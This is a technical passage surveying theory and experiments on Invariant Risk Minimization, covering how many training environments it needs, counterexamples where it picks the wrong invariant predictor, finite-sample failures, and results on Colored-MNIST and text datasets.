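The earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear predictors requires more environments. If the input has D dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, the theorem requires more than D − r + D/r environments. When D is 9 and r is 3, that means at least ten. For an image, D is in the hundreds or thousands. They call the result pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't establish what IRM returns with fewer environments.

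Later work calls the number of training environments a method needs its environment complexity. For IRM in this kind of model, it grows in proportion to d. In *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, under a variant of the model, neither ERM nor IRM can generalize with fewer environments, while an algorithm that repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of d. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) presents two algorithms, ISR-Mean, which needs a number of environments proportional to d, and ISR-Cov, which needs only a constant number. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the approach to regression, with d + 1 environments, and to multiclass classification, where more classes reduce the number of environments needed.

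A constant number of environments can be enough because the data may contain evidence that IRM's constraint ignores. In the example with φ(X) = 2C + S, the variance of S given the label doubles between the two environments while that of C stays the same, which is enough to identify S as the unstable feature. IRM requires only that the mean label given φ(X) be the same in both environments, and this condition holds. Methods that use the variances depend on the model, and would not help in the case with means (3, 1) and (1, 3), where all variances are equal.

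### When training invariances extend to new environments

The Gaussian results come from counting dimensions in one particular model. Kamath and colleagues studied a more general setting, in which a numerical parameter θ generates a family of environments. They asked when a predictor that is invariant on the training environments remains invariant on the rest of the family.

It is not enough for the environments to change continuously with θ. A counterexample uses the two-bit problem and varies θ from 0 to 1.

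| Range of θ | α (error of X1) | β (error of X2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | fixed at 0.1 | rises from 0 to 0.3 |
| ¼ to 1 | rises from 0.1 to 1 | fixed at 0.3 |

Suppose training covers all of the infinitely many environments with θ below ¼. X1 is perfectly stable there and X2 is not, so unrestricted IRM returns 0.8·X1, with a risk of 0.18. Above θ = ¼, X2 becomes the stable bit, and X1 becomes steadily less reliable until it is always wrong. The risk of 0.8·X1 rises towards 1.62. The training environments contain no evidence of this change, so no method could predict it from them.

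Kamath and colleagues rule out such turns by assuming that the probability of each combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The values of an analytic function on a small interval determine its values everywhere on a connected range. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, then for almost any two environments, every predictor that passes the unrestricted constraint in both also passes it in the whole family.

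The proof relies on the number of ways to merge inputs being finite. For each set of inputs that φ might merge, the mean label is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ. Either this mean is the same in every environment in the family, or two environments with randomly drawn θ share it with probability zero. Because there are finitely many such sets, the probability that a coincidence occurs for any of them is also zero.

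"Almost any" does exclude some pairs. If β = θ(1 − θ), for instance, the environments at θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 are identical, so X2 passes in both. The theorem's analytic families also exclude inputs like T, which identify the environment perfectly. Such an input would have to switch from T = 1 to T = 2 as θ varies, but in an analytic family, a combination that has probability zero on a whole interval of θ has probability zero everywhere.

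The guarantee is weaker for linear IRM. Its candidate functions have continuously adjustable outputs, so there are infinitely many of them, and the proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, such as an interval of θ. Two environments were enough in the two-bit problem only because the derivative there is linear in β.

When there are infinitely many possible inputs, as with any continuous feature, Kamath and colleagues' proof for unrestricted IRM again requires the training environments to have positive measure. They left open whether a finite number of environments could be enough. In the Gaussian model, two are not enough, because with two spurious dimensions almost every pair of environments admits a direction p. If φ can be nonlinear, no fixed number is enough, even with a single spurious feature.

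A last new, unpublished example shows why. Let S have variance 1, with mean Y in the first environment and 2Y in the second. No linear function of S passes the constraint. But let g(S) be the sign of S, reversed whenever |S| exceeds a cutoff just above 3. The sign of S matches the label 84.1% of the time in the first environment and 97.7% in the second, and the reversal lowers these rates by 2.3 and 15.9 points. g(S) therefore matches the label 81.9% of the time in both environments, so its relation to the label is the same in each and it passes the unrestricted constraint.

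If there is also an invariant feature C with mean Y and variance 1, exact IRM can do better by adding g(S) than by using C alone.

| Features used | Training error | Error when the means of S reverse |
|---|---|---|
| C | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| C and g(S) | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A third environment would break this g, but a different set of reversals would work in its place. A theorem of Lyapunov on continuous distributions guarantees that, for any finite number of training environments, some yes-or-no function of S matches the label equally often in all of them, and more than half the time. The only exceptions are sets that include an environment where S is useless, or two environments where S has exactly opposite relations to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped that each new environment would remove one degree of freedom from nonlinear representations, as it does from linear ones, but they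 could not find a condition under which this holds. If φ can be any function of a continuous input, it has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so removing one per environment would never be enough.

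## Two invariant predictors and the wrong choice between them

In the last section, spurious predictors passed the constraint because the training environments did not provide enough evidence to rule them out. Exact IRM can also fail when the training environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor correctly and w can be any function. Kamath and colleagues constructed an example with several invariant predictors where the one IRM returns has a worst-case risk no better than a constant predictor's.

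### Two features that are invariant only separately

The label Y is +1 or −1, and each of two independent inputs takes the values −1, 0 and +1. X1 takes each value with probability ⅓ in every environment. The distribution of X2 depends on a parameter θ, which lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and differs between environments:

> X2 = 0 with probability ⅓ + 2θ, and X2 = −1 or +1 with probability ⅓ − θ each.

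X2 resembles a sensor that sometimes gives no reading. As θ rises from −1/6 to 1/3, the share of missing readings rises from 0 to 1. The mean label is

> E[Y | X1, X2] = 0.3·(X1 + X2) + g(X1, X2),

where g is a correction that depends on θ:

| g(X1, X2) | X2 = −1 | X2 = 0 | X2 = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = −1 | θ(θ + ⅔) | −2θ(⅓ − θ) | 3θ² |
| X1 = 0 | −2θ(⅓ − θ) | 0 | 2θ(⅓ − θ) |
| X1 = +1 | −3θ² | 2θ(⅓ − θ) | −θ(θ + ⅔) |

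The correction averages to zero over X2 for each value of X1. In the bottom row, for instance, weighting the entries by the probabilities of X2 gives

> (⅓ − θ)·[−3θ² + 2θ(⅓ + 2θ) − θ(θ + ⅔)] = 0.

Each column also sums to zero, so the correction averages to zero over X1 for each value of X2. X1 and X2 both have mean zero, so E[Y | X1] = 0.3·X1 and E[Y | X2] = 0.3·X2 in every environment, which makes each feature invariant on its own.

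The correction prevents IRM from using both features at once. Without it, the full input would also be invariant, and IRM would return 0.3·(X1 + X2), whose risk of 0.44 + 0.09θ never exceeds 0.47. With the correction, the mean label at X1 = X2 = +1 is 0.657 when θ = −0.1 and 0.631 when θ = −0.05, so the full input violates the invariance constraint.

### No other invariant predictor competes

Nine possible inputs have 511 non-empty subsets that a representation could merge, and Kamath and colleagues used a computer algebra program to find the mean label on each subset as a function of θ. The mean is constant in θ for 37 subsets, and for 31 of those it is zero. The other six are:

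| Subset | Mean label |
|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 0.3 |
| X1 = −1 | −0.3 |
| X1 = 0 or +1 | 0.15 |
| X1 = −1 or 0 | −0.15 |
| X2 = +1 | 0.3 |
| X2 = −1 | −0.3 |

An invariant predictor can give a non-zero output only on one of these six subsets. Every subset defined by X1 overlaps every subset defined by X2, and a representation cannot put one input in two subsets, so no invariant predictor uses both features. The candidates are 0.3·X1, 0.3·X2, the constant 0, and two coarser versions of 0.3·X1 that each merge X1 = 0 with one neighbouring value.

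The result on analytic families in the last section shows that almost any two training environments are enough to find this list. One exception is the pair θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, which have the same mean label, −0.03, at X1 = +1 and X2 = −1 but different mean labels elsewhere.

### Training risk selects the wrong one

An invariant predictor f outputs the mean label given φ(X), so its risk is ½(1 − E[f(X)²]). For 0.3·X1, E[X1²] = ⅔ and the risk is

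> ½(1 − 0.09·⅔) = 0.47.

For 0.3·X2, E[X2²] = ⅔ − 2θ and the risk is

> ½(1 − 0.09·(⅔ − 2θ)) = 0.47 + 0.09θ.

The two coarser versions of 0.3·X1 have a risk of 0.4775 in every environment, so IRM never selects them. If θ is below 0 in every training environment, IRM returns 0.3·X2. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always 0 and the risk of 0.3·X2 approaches 0.5, the risk of always predicting 0. Among the invariant predictors, 0.3·X1 has the lowest worst-case risk.

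Adding more environments with θ below 0 does not change which predictor IRM chooses. IRM minimizes total risk, so its choice depends only on the average θ, and one or two environments with positive θ may not change it. For example, with θ near −0.15, −0.1 and 0.2, the average is slightly negative, so IRM still returns 0.3·X2, although 0.3·X1 has lower risk in the third environment.

0.3·X2 is an invariant predictor by IRM's definition, both in the training environments and in all others. The error comes from choosing between invariant predictors by their training risk. The logistic loss leads to the same choice, because the risks are 0.663 for the predictor based on X1 and 0.663 + 0.091θ for the one based on X2.

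The damage is limited because a predictor that is invariant across all environments outputs the correct conditional mean in each of them. Under square loss, it therefore never does worse than the best constant prediction. At worst it becomes uninformative, as X2 does here, rather than misleading, as the colour of a digit was.

Even so, ERM does better than IRM in this example. In a new, unpublished calculation, the training environments have θ close to −0.1 and −0.05.

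| θ | Share of cases with X2 = 0 | ERM | IRM (0.3·X2) | 0.3·X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (training) | 13% | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.47 |
| −0.05 (training) | 23% | 0.435 | 0.466 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.441 | 0.470 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.461 | 0.488 | 0.47 |
| approaching 1/3 | 100% | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.47 |

ERM has a lower risk than IRM throughout the family. It uses both features, so it still has X1 when X2 stops giving readings. Its worst-case risk of 0.471 is almost as low as that of 0.3·X1, and it does better than 0.3·X1 in most environments. Choosing the correct invariant predictor would therefore have gained very little over ignoring the environments.

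### Would a stricter definition of invariance help?

Because the label takes only two values, both predictors remain invariant even if we require the whole distribution of Y given φ(X), and not only its mean, to agree across environments.

A stricter condition is that the joint distribution of Y and φ(X) be the same in every environment. A predictor that satisfies it has the same risk in every environment, because risk is an average over that joint distribution, so its training risk equals its worst-case risk. X1 satisfies the condition, but X2 does not, because its own distribution varies with θ. IRM with this condition would therefore return 0.3·X1.

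Kamath and colleagues consider the condition too strict for general use. No representation can satisfy it if the distribution of Y differs between environments, as when one hospital treats sicker patients than another. It can also discard useful features even when the distribution of Y is stable. If X2 were the only input in the example, 0.3·X2 would be the best possible predictor in every environment, and IRM would return it. But the joint condition would leave only the constant 0, because any way of splitting the three values of X2 into groups gives group sizes that vary with θ. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the full set of environments.

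### A theorem under which exact IRM succeeds

Toyota and Fukumizu take their assumption about that set from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). They split the input into two real-valued vectors, X1 and X2, and fix one conditional distribution of Y given X1. The set of environments contains *every* joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y that keeps this conditional distribution, so X1 may be distributed in any way, and X2 may have any relation to X1 and Y.

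In their version of IRM, φ and w can be any continuous functions, and φ counts as invariant if the distribution of Y given φ(X) is the same in every training environment. For square loss, the theorem has four conditions:

1. Every continuous φ that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover every possible value of X1.
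3. φ has more output dimensions than X1. (The proof also works if the numbers are equal.)
4. Y given X1 has a probability density that varies continuously with both Y and X1.

Under these conditions, every exact solution of IRM minimizes worst-case risk over all predictors, including those that are not invariant.

For classification with cross-entropy loss, the fourth condition instead requires at least two labels to have positive probability at every value of X1. The argument also depends on the label probabilities varying continuously with X1, which the published statement does not require. Otherwise w, which is continuous, could be wrong at an isolated point.

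The first of the proof's three steps shows that the conditional mean m(X1) = E[Y | X1] minimizes worst-case risk under square loss. For any environment, there is another with the same distribution of X1 and Y in which X2 is pure noise. No predictor has lower risk than m(X1) in this second environment, and m(X1) has the same risk in both. Every predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least that of m(X1).

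The second step shows that an invariant φ cannot depend on X2. Suppose φ takes different values at (x, s) and (x, t), where x is a value of X1 and s and t are values of X2. Fix X1 at x and choose a set N of labels whose probability given x is strictly between 0 and 1. In one environment, let X2 be s when Y is in N and t otherwise. In another, swap s and t. The feature value φ(x, s) then implies that Y is in N in the first environment but not in the second, so φ is not invariant. This step needs some uncertainty in the label, which is why the cross-entropy version requires two possible labels.

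The first condition therefore restricts IRM to functions of X1. The third condition lets φ keep all of X1, and the outer minimization then selects m(X1) wherever there are training data. The second condition and continuity extend this to every value of X1.

For real-valued labels, the theorem's definition of invariance is stricter than requiring equal means. The same proof also works for the weaker definition if we restate the first condition in terms of means, because we can choose N so that the mean label is different inside N than outside it.

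### Why the theorem does not rule out the counterexample

The theorem is stated for real-valued inputs, but its argument carries over to inputs with finitely many values. Consider the set of all environments in which E[Y | X1] = 0.3·X1. In one of them, X2 = −Y, so the predictor 0.3·X2 has a risk of ½·1.3² = 0.845, and X2 is not invariant across the set. But X2 passes the invariance test in the training environments of Kamath and colleagues, so the first condition of the theorem fails.

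If the set contains only the environments generated by θ, the first condition holds for almost any training pair. But the set is then too small for the theorem, whose proof uses other environments to show that an invariant φ cannot depend on X2.

The roles of the two features can be exchanged. If the possible environments are all those that keep E[Y | X2] = 0.3·X2, then 0.3·X2 is worst-case optimal and 0.3·X1 can have a risk of 0.845. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which predictor is right. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that a predictor based on an invariant set of inputs is optimal over all distributions that keep the label's relation to that set. Kühne and colleagues point out that these distributions change with the chosen set, so the result does not determine which invariant set to use.

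Worst-case optimality over such a large set can also be a weak guarantee. The set that keeps E[Y | X1] = 0.3·X1 includes an environment where X1 is always 0. The risk of 0.3·X1 there is 0.5, so its worst-case risk is no better than that of the constant 0, although its risk is at least as low in every environment. The guarantee is more useful in the two-bit environments with α = 0.25, because X1 is equally informative at both of its values and 0.5·X1 has a worst-case risk of 0.375.

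Predictors with the same worst-case risk can differ in average risk. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied a linear regression in which a spurious feature equals a coefficient times Y plus noise, with the coefficient drawn at random for each environment. If the coefficients are centred on zero, the invariant predictor has a lower average risk on new environments than a regression on the pooled data. If they are centred elsewhere, its average risk is lower once they vary enough.

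### Which conditions could be checked

| Condition | Loss | Can it be checked in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training invariances hold everywhere | both | no, since it concerns unseen environments |
| Training covers all values of X1 | both | only if X1 is known |
| φ has enough dimensions | both | the designer can make φ large, but the dimension of X1 may be unknown |
| Continuous density of Y given X1 | square | not from a finite sample, but it is a mild assumption |
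| At least two possible labels at every X1 | cross-entropy | partly, by labelling similar inputs repeatedly |

The first condition is the most important. Data can show that a relation is stable across the training environments, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that its stability in a new environment is an assumption. They doubt that any useful guarantee about unseen environments is possible without such an assumption. Toyota and Fukumizu report that no sufficient conditions on the training environments are known for their setting.

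The condition is also stronger than necessary for IRM to succeed. In the two-bit environments, the uninformative product X1·X2 counts as invariant however many values of β the training data include. The theorem's larger set contains an environment where X2 = X1·Y, so the product equals the label there. The first condition therefore fails even in the example with α = 0.25, where IRM returned the right predictor. IRM succeeded because the extra representation did not help predict the label in training, so the outer minimization did not select it.

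Covering all values of X1 is hard when X1 is a high-dimensional property such as an animal's shape, and nothing determines the prediction where training data are missing. Requiring two possible labels excludes tasks where the stable features completely determine the label, which may include the cow and camel example. Toyota and Fukumizu expect this requirement to hold when classes are finely divided and hard to tell apart.

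### Choosing among invariant predictors in causal models

Selecting by training risk is safe if one invariant representation contains all the information in every other invariant representation. The predictor built on it then has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in every environment, not only in the training environments. In Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, X1 has this property. In the counterexample, no representation has it, because X1 and X2 carry different information and their combination is not invariant.

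Kühne and colleagues describe a class of causal models in which environments may change how some inputs arise, but not how the label arises from its causes. These models have a best invariant set of inputs, called the stable blanket. It contains the label's causes, the direct effects of the label that changes of environment do not influence, and the other causes of those effects. The stable blanket has the lowest risk of any invariant set in every environment, provided that no two variables are independent merely because separate influences cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness.

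The counterexample of Kamath and colleagues violates faithfulness because θ affects X2 and X2 predicts Y, yet Y is independent of θ both overall and given X2. No causal graph produces this pattern without an exact cancellation. So within this class of models, if the training data identify the invariant sets of inputs correctly, choosing the wrong one requires a coincidence.

The best invariant predictor may not be the best predictor. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin flip coded 0 or 1, and the environment controls how X2 depends on Y. If X2 = 0, X1 equals Y. If X2 = 1, X1 differs from Y with probability p < ½. Only the constant prediction ½ is invariant, and its mean squared error is 0.25. Another predictor outputs X1 when X2 = 0, and when X2 = 1 it outputs 1 − p if X1 = 1 and p if X1 = 0. Its error is at most p(1 − p) in every environment, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.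 Unrestricted IRM would still return the constant ½ if its training environments revealed the invariances correctly.

Using more of the stable information is not always better either. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors of this second kind, which apply one fixed rule everywhere but need not be optimal in each environment. The rule gives the mean label that would result if an outside intervention set the changeable inputs. For the same causal graph, the paper proves that a rule using X1 can have a higher worst-case risk than one that ignores it.

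In a new, unpublished example, 10% of patients have a disease, and X2 records whether a diagnostic test is working. A working test is positive for every sick patient and for one in nine healthy patients, so a positive result means a 50% chance of disease and a negative result means none. The rule predicts these probabilities when the test works and 10% when it is broken, because a broken test gives random results. In an environment where the test works only for healthy patients, the rule's mean squared error is 0.106, compared with 0.09 for always predicting 10%.

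Liu and colleagues therefore select by estimated worst-case risk instead of validation loss. To estimate this risk, they train a neural network to set the changeable inputs as harmfully as possible, and measure how each candidate predictor performs. In a test on predicting a score of daily functioning in Alzheimer's disease, the estimated risk ranked the candidates consistently with each one's largest actual error across patient groups, while validation loss did not. The method needs a causal graph learned from the data, and it assumes that every mechanism that can change in deployment also changes somewhere in training.

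## Finite samples and trained networks

Most of the counterexamples so far use exact expected risks and a search over all possible functions. In practice, researchers estimate the risks from a sample, choose φ from the functions a neural network can represent, and search by gradient descent. These differences can hide the failures predicted for unlimited data, and they add new ones.

### Exact constraints on a finite sample

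A stable feature looks slightly unstable in a finite sample. If X1 is wrong with probability 0.25 in every environment, its error rate in a sample of 7,500 typically differs from 0.25 by about 0.005. So the mean label given X1 differs a little between environments, and X1 fails the unrestricted constraint. A representation that discards the input also fails, unless the labels occur in exactly the same proportions in every sample. Kamath and colleagues consider it extremely likely that no predictor will satisfy the exact constraint.

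Linear IRM always has at least one candidate, the constant 0, because rescaling does not change it. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three training environments, where (α, β) equals (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3), and both versions of exact IRM return 0.5·X1. When they change the values to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302) to imitate sampling error, the constant 0 is the only candidate left, so linear IRM returns it.

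A short calculation explains the collapse. For a general function f = c + w₁·X1 + w₂·X2 + d·X1·X2, the linear condition in one environment is

> S + 2ab·P = a·w₁ + b·w₂, where S = c² + d² + w₁² + w₂² and P = w₁w₂ + cd.

Any number of environments imposes only two separate requirements if a is the same in all of them, but once a varies, the third environment adds a third requirement. Solving the three perturbed equations gives w₂ = 0.725·w₁, P = 0.724·w₁ and S = 0.500·w₁. S can never be smaller than 2|P|, so w₁ must be zero, which makes S zero too.

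Extra environments do harm here, although they did none with unlimited data. In a new, unpublished calculation with only the first two perturbed environments, linear IRM still returns a predictor that uses X1, though a poor one. Its average training risk is 0.427, compared with 0.375 for 0.5·X1 and 0.5 for the constant 0.

Images cause the opposite problem because two photographs are almost never identical. If φ keeps the whole input, the samples from different environments share no values, and the unrestricted constraint holds automatically. A predictor that memorizes the training labels then satisfies exact IRM. Under square loss, it also satisfies linear IRM, because the derivative is zero when every training error is zero. Grunenwald and colleagues raise a related concern that networks with far more parameters than they need may satisfy the penalty without generalizing any better.

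### Tolerating small violations

IRMv1 handles sampling error better because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. In the three perturbed environments, the squared derivatives for 0.5·X1 sum to only 0.000051. This predictor has a total risk of 1.126, compared with 1.5 for the constant 0, so its IRMv1 objective is lower until λ reaches about 7,300. Kamath and colleagues computed the IRMv1 solutions with and without the perturbation and found them similar for small λ. At a large enough λ, the solution for the perturbed environments jumps to the constant 0.

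The order in which λ and the sample size n grow therefore matters. For a fixed sample, raising λ probably leads to linear IRM on that sample, which may have no useful solution. For a fixed λ, collecting more data leads to the IRMv1 solution for unlimited data. To approach linear IRM for unlimited data, both must grow, with λ growing slowly enough. Kamath and colleagues do not give a rate, but a rough one follows from the sampling error in the derivative, which shrinks like 1/√n. A truly invariant predictor therefore has a penalty of about λ/n, which vanishes only if λ grows more slowly than n. At α = 0.1, even this schedule leads to f₊, the wrong solution that linear IRM selects.

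Another approach keeps the constraint but allows a small violation ε. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* studies a version of linear IRM that limits the average squared derivative to ε. For certain linear and polynomial causal models with enough training environments, it proves that the solution lies within a distance proportional to √ε of the ideal predictor. The sample size in this guarantee grows like 1/ε², so halving the guaranteed distance takes 16 times as much data. In the same models, ERM stays biased no matter how much data is used. If the input has the same relation to the label in every environment, both methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data.

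Kamath and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation of unrestricted IRM, in which the risk of w must come within ε of the lowest possible risk in each environment. They leave open how to implement it. One would have to choose ε carefully in the two-bit environments with α = 0.25 and training β of 0.1 and 0.2. In a new, unpublished calculation, sampling error makes X1 miss exact optimality by about 0.4/n on average, where n is the number of examples per environment. A spurious representation, which separates the two inputs where the bits agree and merges the two where they disagree, misses it by only 0.0006. Once ε is large enough to admit this representation, IRM selects it, because its average training risk is 0.233, compared with 0.375 for X1. At β = 0.9, however, its risk is 0.75. An ε that accepts X1 and rejects the spurious representation exists with several thousand examples per environment,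 but not with a few hundred.

### Colored-MNIST with a more reliable digit

Kamath and colleagues used Colored-MNIST to test whether the failure at α = 0.1 also occurs in trained networks. In this dataset, the digit's shape corresponds to X1 and its color to X2.

Their standard network was the one Arjovsky and colleagues had used. It passes the red and green channels of a 14 × 14 image through fully connected layers to a single output. They trained it for 501 steps on the full training set. For IRMv1, λ started at 1 and switched after 50 to 250 steps to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. They ran each method 100 times, each time with a new random split of the data and randomly chosen layer width, learning rate, weight decay and, for IRMv1, λ.

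The comparison also depends on how one picks a network from these runs. Arjovsky and colleagues picked the IRMv1 settings with the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* environments, but chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues considered this a significant advantage for IRMv1. They instead compared the full spread of test losses and noted which network had the lowest training objective. To rank the IRMv1 networks by that objective, they fixed λ at 1,000,000.

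In the original setting, with α = 0.25 and square loss, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, though slightly higher than the best invariant predictor. But the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective did notably worse at test than a predictor that always outputs 0. A practitioner without access to the test environment could easily have picked a bad network from a generally good set.

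With α = 0.1 and training β of 0.2 and 0.25, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM. The two methods had about the same test loss, and the network selected for each did about as well as the constant 0. The theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, but in this network it did not.

There are at least two likely reasons. The exact solutions have test risks of 0.304 for ERM and 0.382 for linear IRM, but the selected networks had risks near 0.5, so other errors were larger than the difference the researchers were looking for. The penalty was also often too weak. As calculated earlier, f₊ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM predictor only when λ exceeds about 1,900, and roughly a third of the random draws of λ were below that.

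Kamath and colleagues built a split network to get closer to the two-bit problem. One branch reduces a greyscale image to a single number, another assigns a number to each color, and a small layer combines the two. IRMv1's disadvantage relative to ERM was more apparent in this network.

They also exchanged the roles of the two features, making color stable and the digit spurious. This swap leaves the two-bit problem unchanged, but a network can identify a color far more easily than a digit. The predicted disadvantage was clearest in the split network with color as the stable feature, where IRMv1 typically did worse than ERM. The failure was generally harder to see with logistic loss, but was again more evident when color was stable. The failure therefore occurs in trained networks, but it is most visible when the network receives something close to two clean bits.

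### Solving the two-level problem more faithfully

If the gradient penalty were the main problem, a method that stayed closer to the two-level problem should do much better. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* proposed such a method, BLOC-IRM, and compared it with ERM and seven existing IRM variants on seven datasets. Each training step of BLOC-IRM has three parts:

1. Each environment has its own classifier on top of a shared φ and improves it by one gradient step on its own risk.
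2. The method averages these classifiers into one.
3. It updates φ to lower the total risk of the averaged classifier, plus a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that classifier's weights.

The penalty is still necessary because an average of several classifiers may not be optimal in any environment. In a run without the penalty, the gradients stayed large.

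The table gives average accuracy over several test environments.

| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | color | 49.2% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Colored-FMNIST (clothing) | color | 49.8% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | added digit | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Colored-Object | color | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CelebA (smiling) | hair color | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
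| VLCS | surroundings | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| PACS | texture | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

BLOC-IRM scored 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points higher than IRMv1. On the first four datasets, where the researchers had added the shortcut, both methods did far better than ERM. On the other three, no method in the table beat ERM by more than about a point, and IRMv1 did worse than ERM on two.

Ordinary training details mattered about as much. Most earlier experiments on Colored-MNIST had used all 50,000 training images in every gradient step. Switching to batches of about 1,000 raised the average accuracy of the seven existing variants from 67.0% to 68.4%, slightly more than BLOC-IRM gained over IRMv1 on that dataset. The choice of test environment could also reverse the ranking of methods. Of three variants trained with large batches, the game-based method came first at β = 0.9 and last at β below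 0.4. The paper therefore averaged over 19 values of β.

It also repeated the α = 0.1 experiment of Kamath and colleagues:

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.1% | 13.8 points |
| IRMv1 | 76.9% | 27.7 points |
| BLOC-IRM | 84.2% | 11.0 points |

Here IRMv1 was clearly less accurate than ERM. The theory predicts that IRMv1 has higher risk, but not lower accuracy, since the exact solutions of ERM, linear IRM and unrestricted IRM all have 90% accuracy in every environment. The trained networks were less accurate than that, and their accuracy varied between environments, so they must have relied on color more heavily than the exact solutions do. The paper acknowledges that BLOC-IRM's advantage over ERM is small.

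BLOC-IRM allows a non-linear classifier and penalizes the gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights, whereas IRMv1 penalizes the gradient with respect to a single scale factor. If the classifier is linear, this difference does not change the exact constraint, because φ can collapse its features onto a line. A non-linear classifier could make the constraint stricter, but a zero gradient would still not guarantee that the classifier is the best in its class. BLOC-IRM is therefore still a penalized approximation, and its modest gains are weak evidence about unrestricted IRM.

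### Shortcuts in text

Early results for text were mixed in two 2021 studies that Grunenwald and colleagues cite. IRM showed no consistent advantage on the WILDS benchmark, which uses naturally occurring differences between data sources. In a study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

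Grunenwald and colleagues also built their environments deliberately, with three kinds of shortcut: words inserted according to the label, words inserted according to a hidden common cause, and correlations created by selecting examples. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine main comparisons when the shortcut reversed at test time, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data.

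A less artificial test used biographies labelled with profession and gender. For each of ten pairs of professions, the researchers resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the association in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the labels. Average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1. IRMv1 had the higher mean for every pair, but for disc jockeys and paralegals the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than its standard deviation over three runs.

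The advantage nearly disappeared when the shortcut was an actor's name inserted into a film review. With λ = 10, IRMv1 had a test accuracy of 74.5%, against 73.9% for ERM. With λ = 100, it was less sensitive to misleading names but its overall accuracy fell to 70.4%.

The main results use λ = 100, which the researchers chose because it usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on test data with the shortcut reversed. Kamath and colleagues had objected to this kind of advantage. The accuracies from the search over λ are less favorable to IRMv1 than the main results. For shortcuts due to a hidden common cause, ERM was more accurate than IRMv1 at every λ tried, on all three datasets and at all four levels of label noise. These accuracies are averages over different shortcut strengths, which may partly explain the difference from the main results.

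For words inserted according to the label, the results on news articles resemble the two-bit problem:

| Share of labels flipped | ERM | IRMv1, λ = 75 | IRMv1, λ = 100 | IRMv1, λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| 10% | 64.5% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| 25% | 30.9% | 78.4% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

With noisy labels, IRMv1 does far better than ERM, as linear IRM does in the two-bit environments with α = 0.25. With clean labels, the article's content is a very reliable feature, and raising λ from 75 to 125 makes IRMv1 worse than ERM. This fits the prediction that linear IRM is most likely to go wrong when the stable feature is strong, but it does not establish the cause, because f₊ in the two-bit problem has lower confidence in the right answer without lower accuracy. On the other two datasets, where the text is a weaker guide to the label, IRMv1 beats ERM even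 with clean labels.

### When the classes are unbalanced

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared 18 training methods on text from two sources. In the main experiment, positive examples were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, so the source predicted the label. This association reversed in the test data. The tasks were to detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predict death from hospital records, and detect hate speech. The researchers chose settings without using the test data and measured each model's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst.

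Averaged over the three tasks, this accuracy was 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM. Discarding training examples until source and label were uncorrelated gave 65%, the best result in the comparison. Most of the more elaborate methods were within a few points of ERM.

The small gain for IRM is not surprising if each source serves as an environment, because the exact constraint would then rule out even a stable feature. Both classes were equally common overall, so about 80% of examples were positive in one source and 20% in the other. As in CMNIST+, class proportions this different change the probability of the label given a stable feature. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the class proportions the same in every environment.

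### An inventor's assessment

Lopez-Paz gives two plausible reasons for the limited evidence in IRM's favor. A label carries only a few bits of information, so many different predictors fit the same training data. The two-level problem is also non-convex and hard to solve, which led researchers to use approximations such as IRMv1. Neither explains the failure in the α = 0.1 example, where linear IRM selects the wrong predictor even with unlimited data and an exact solution.

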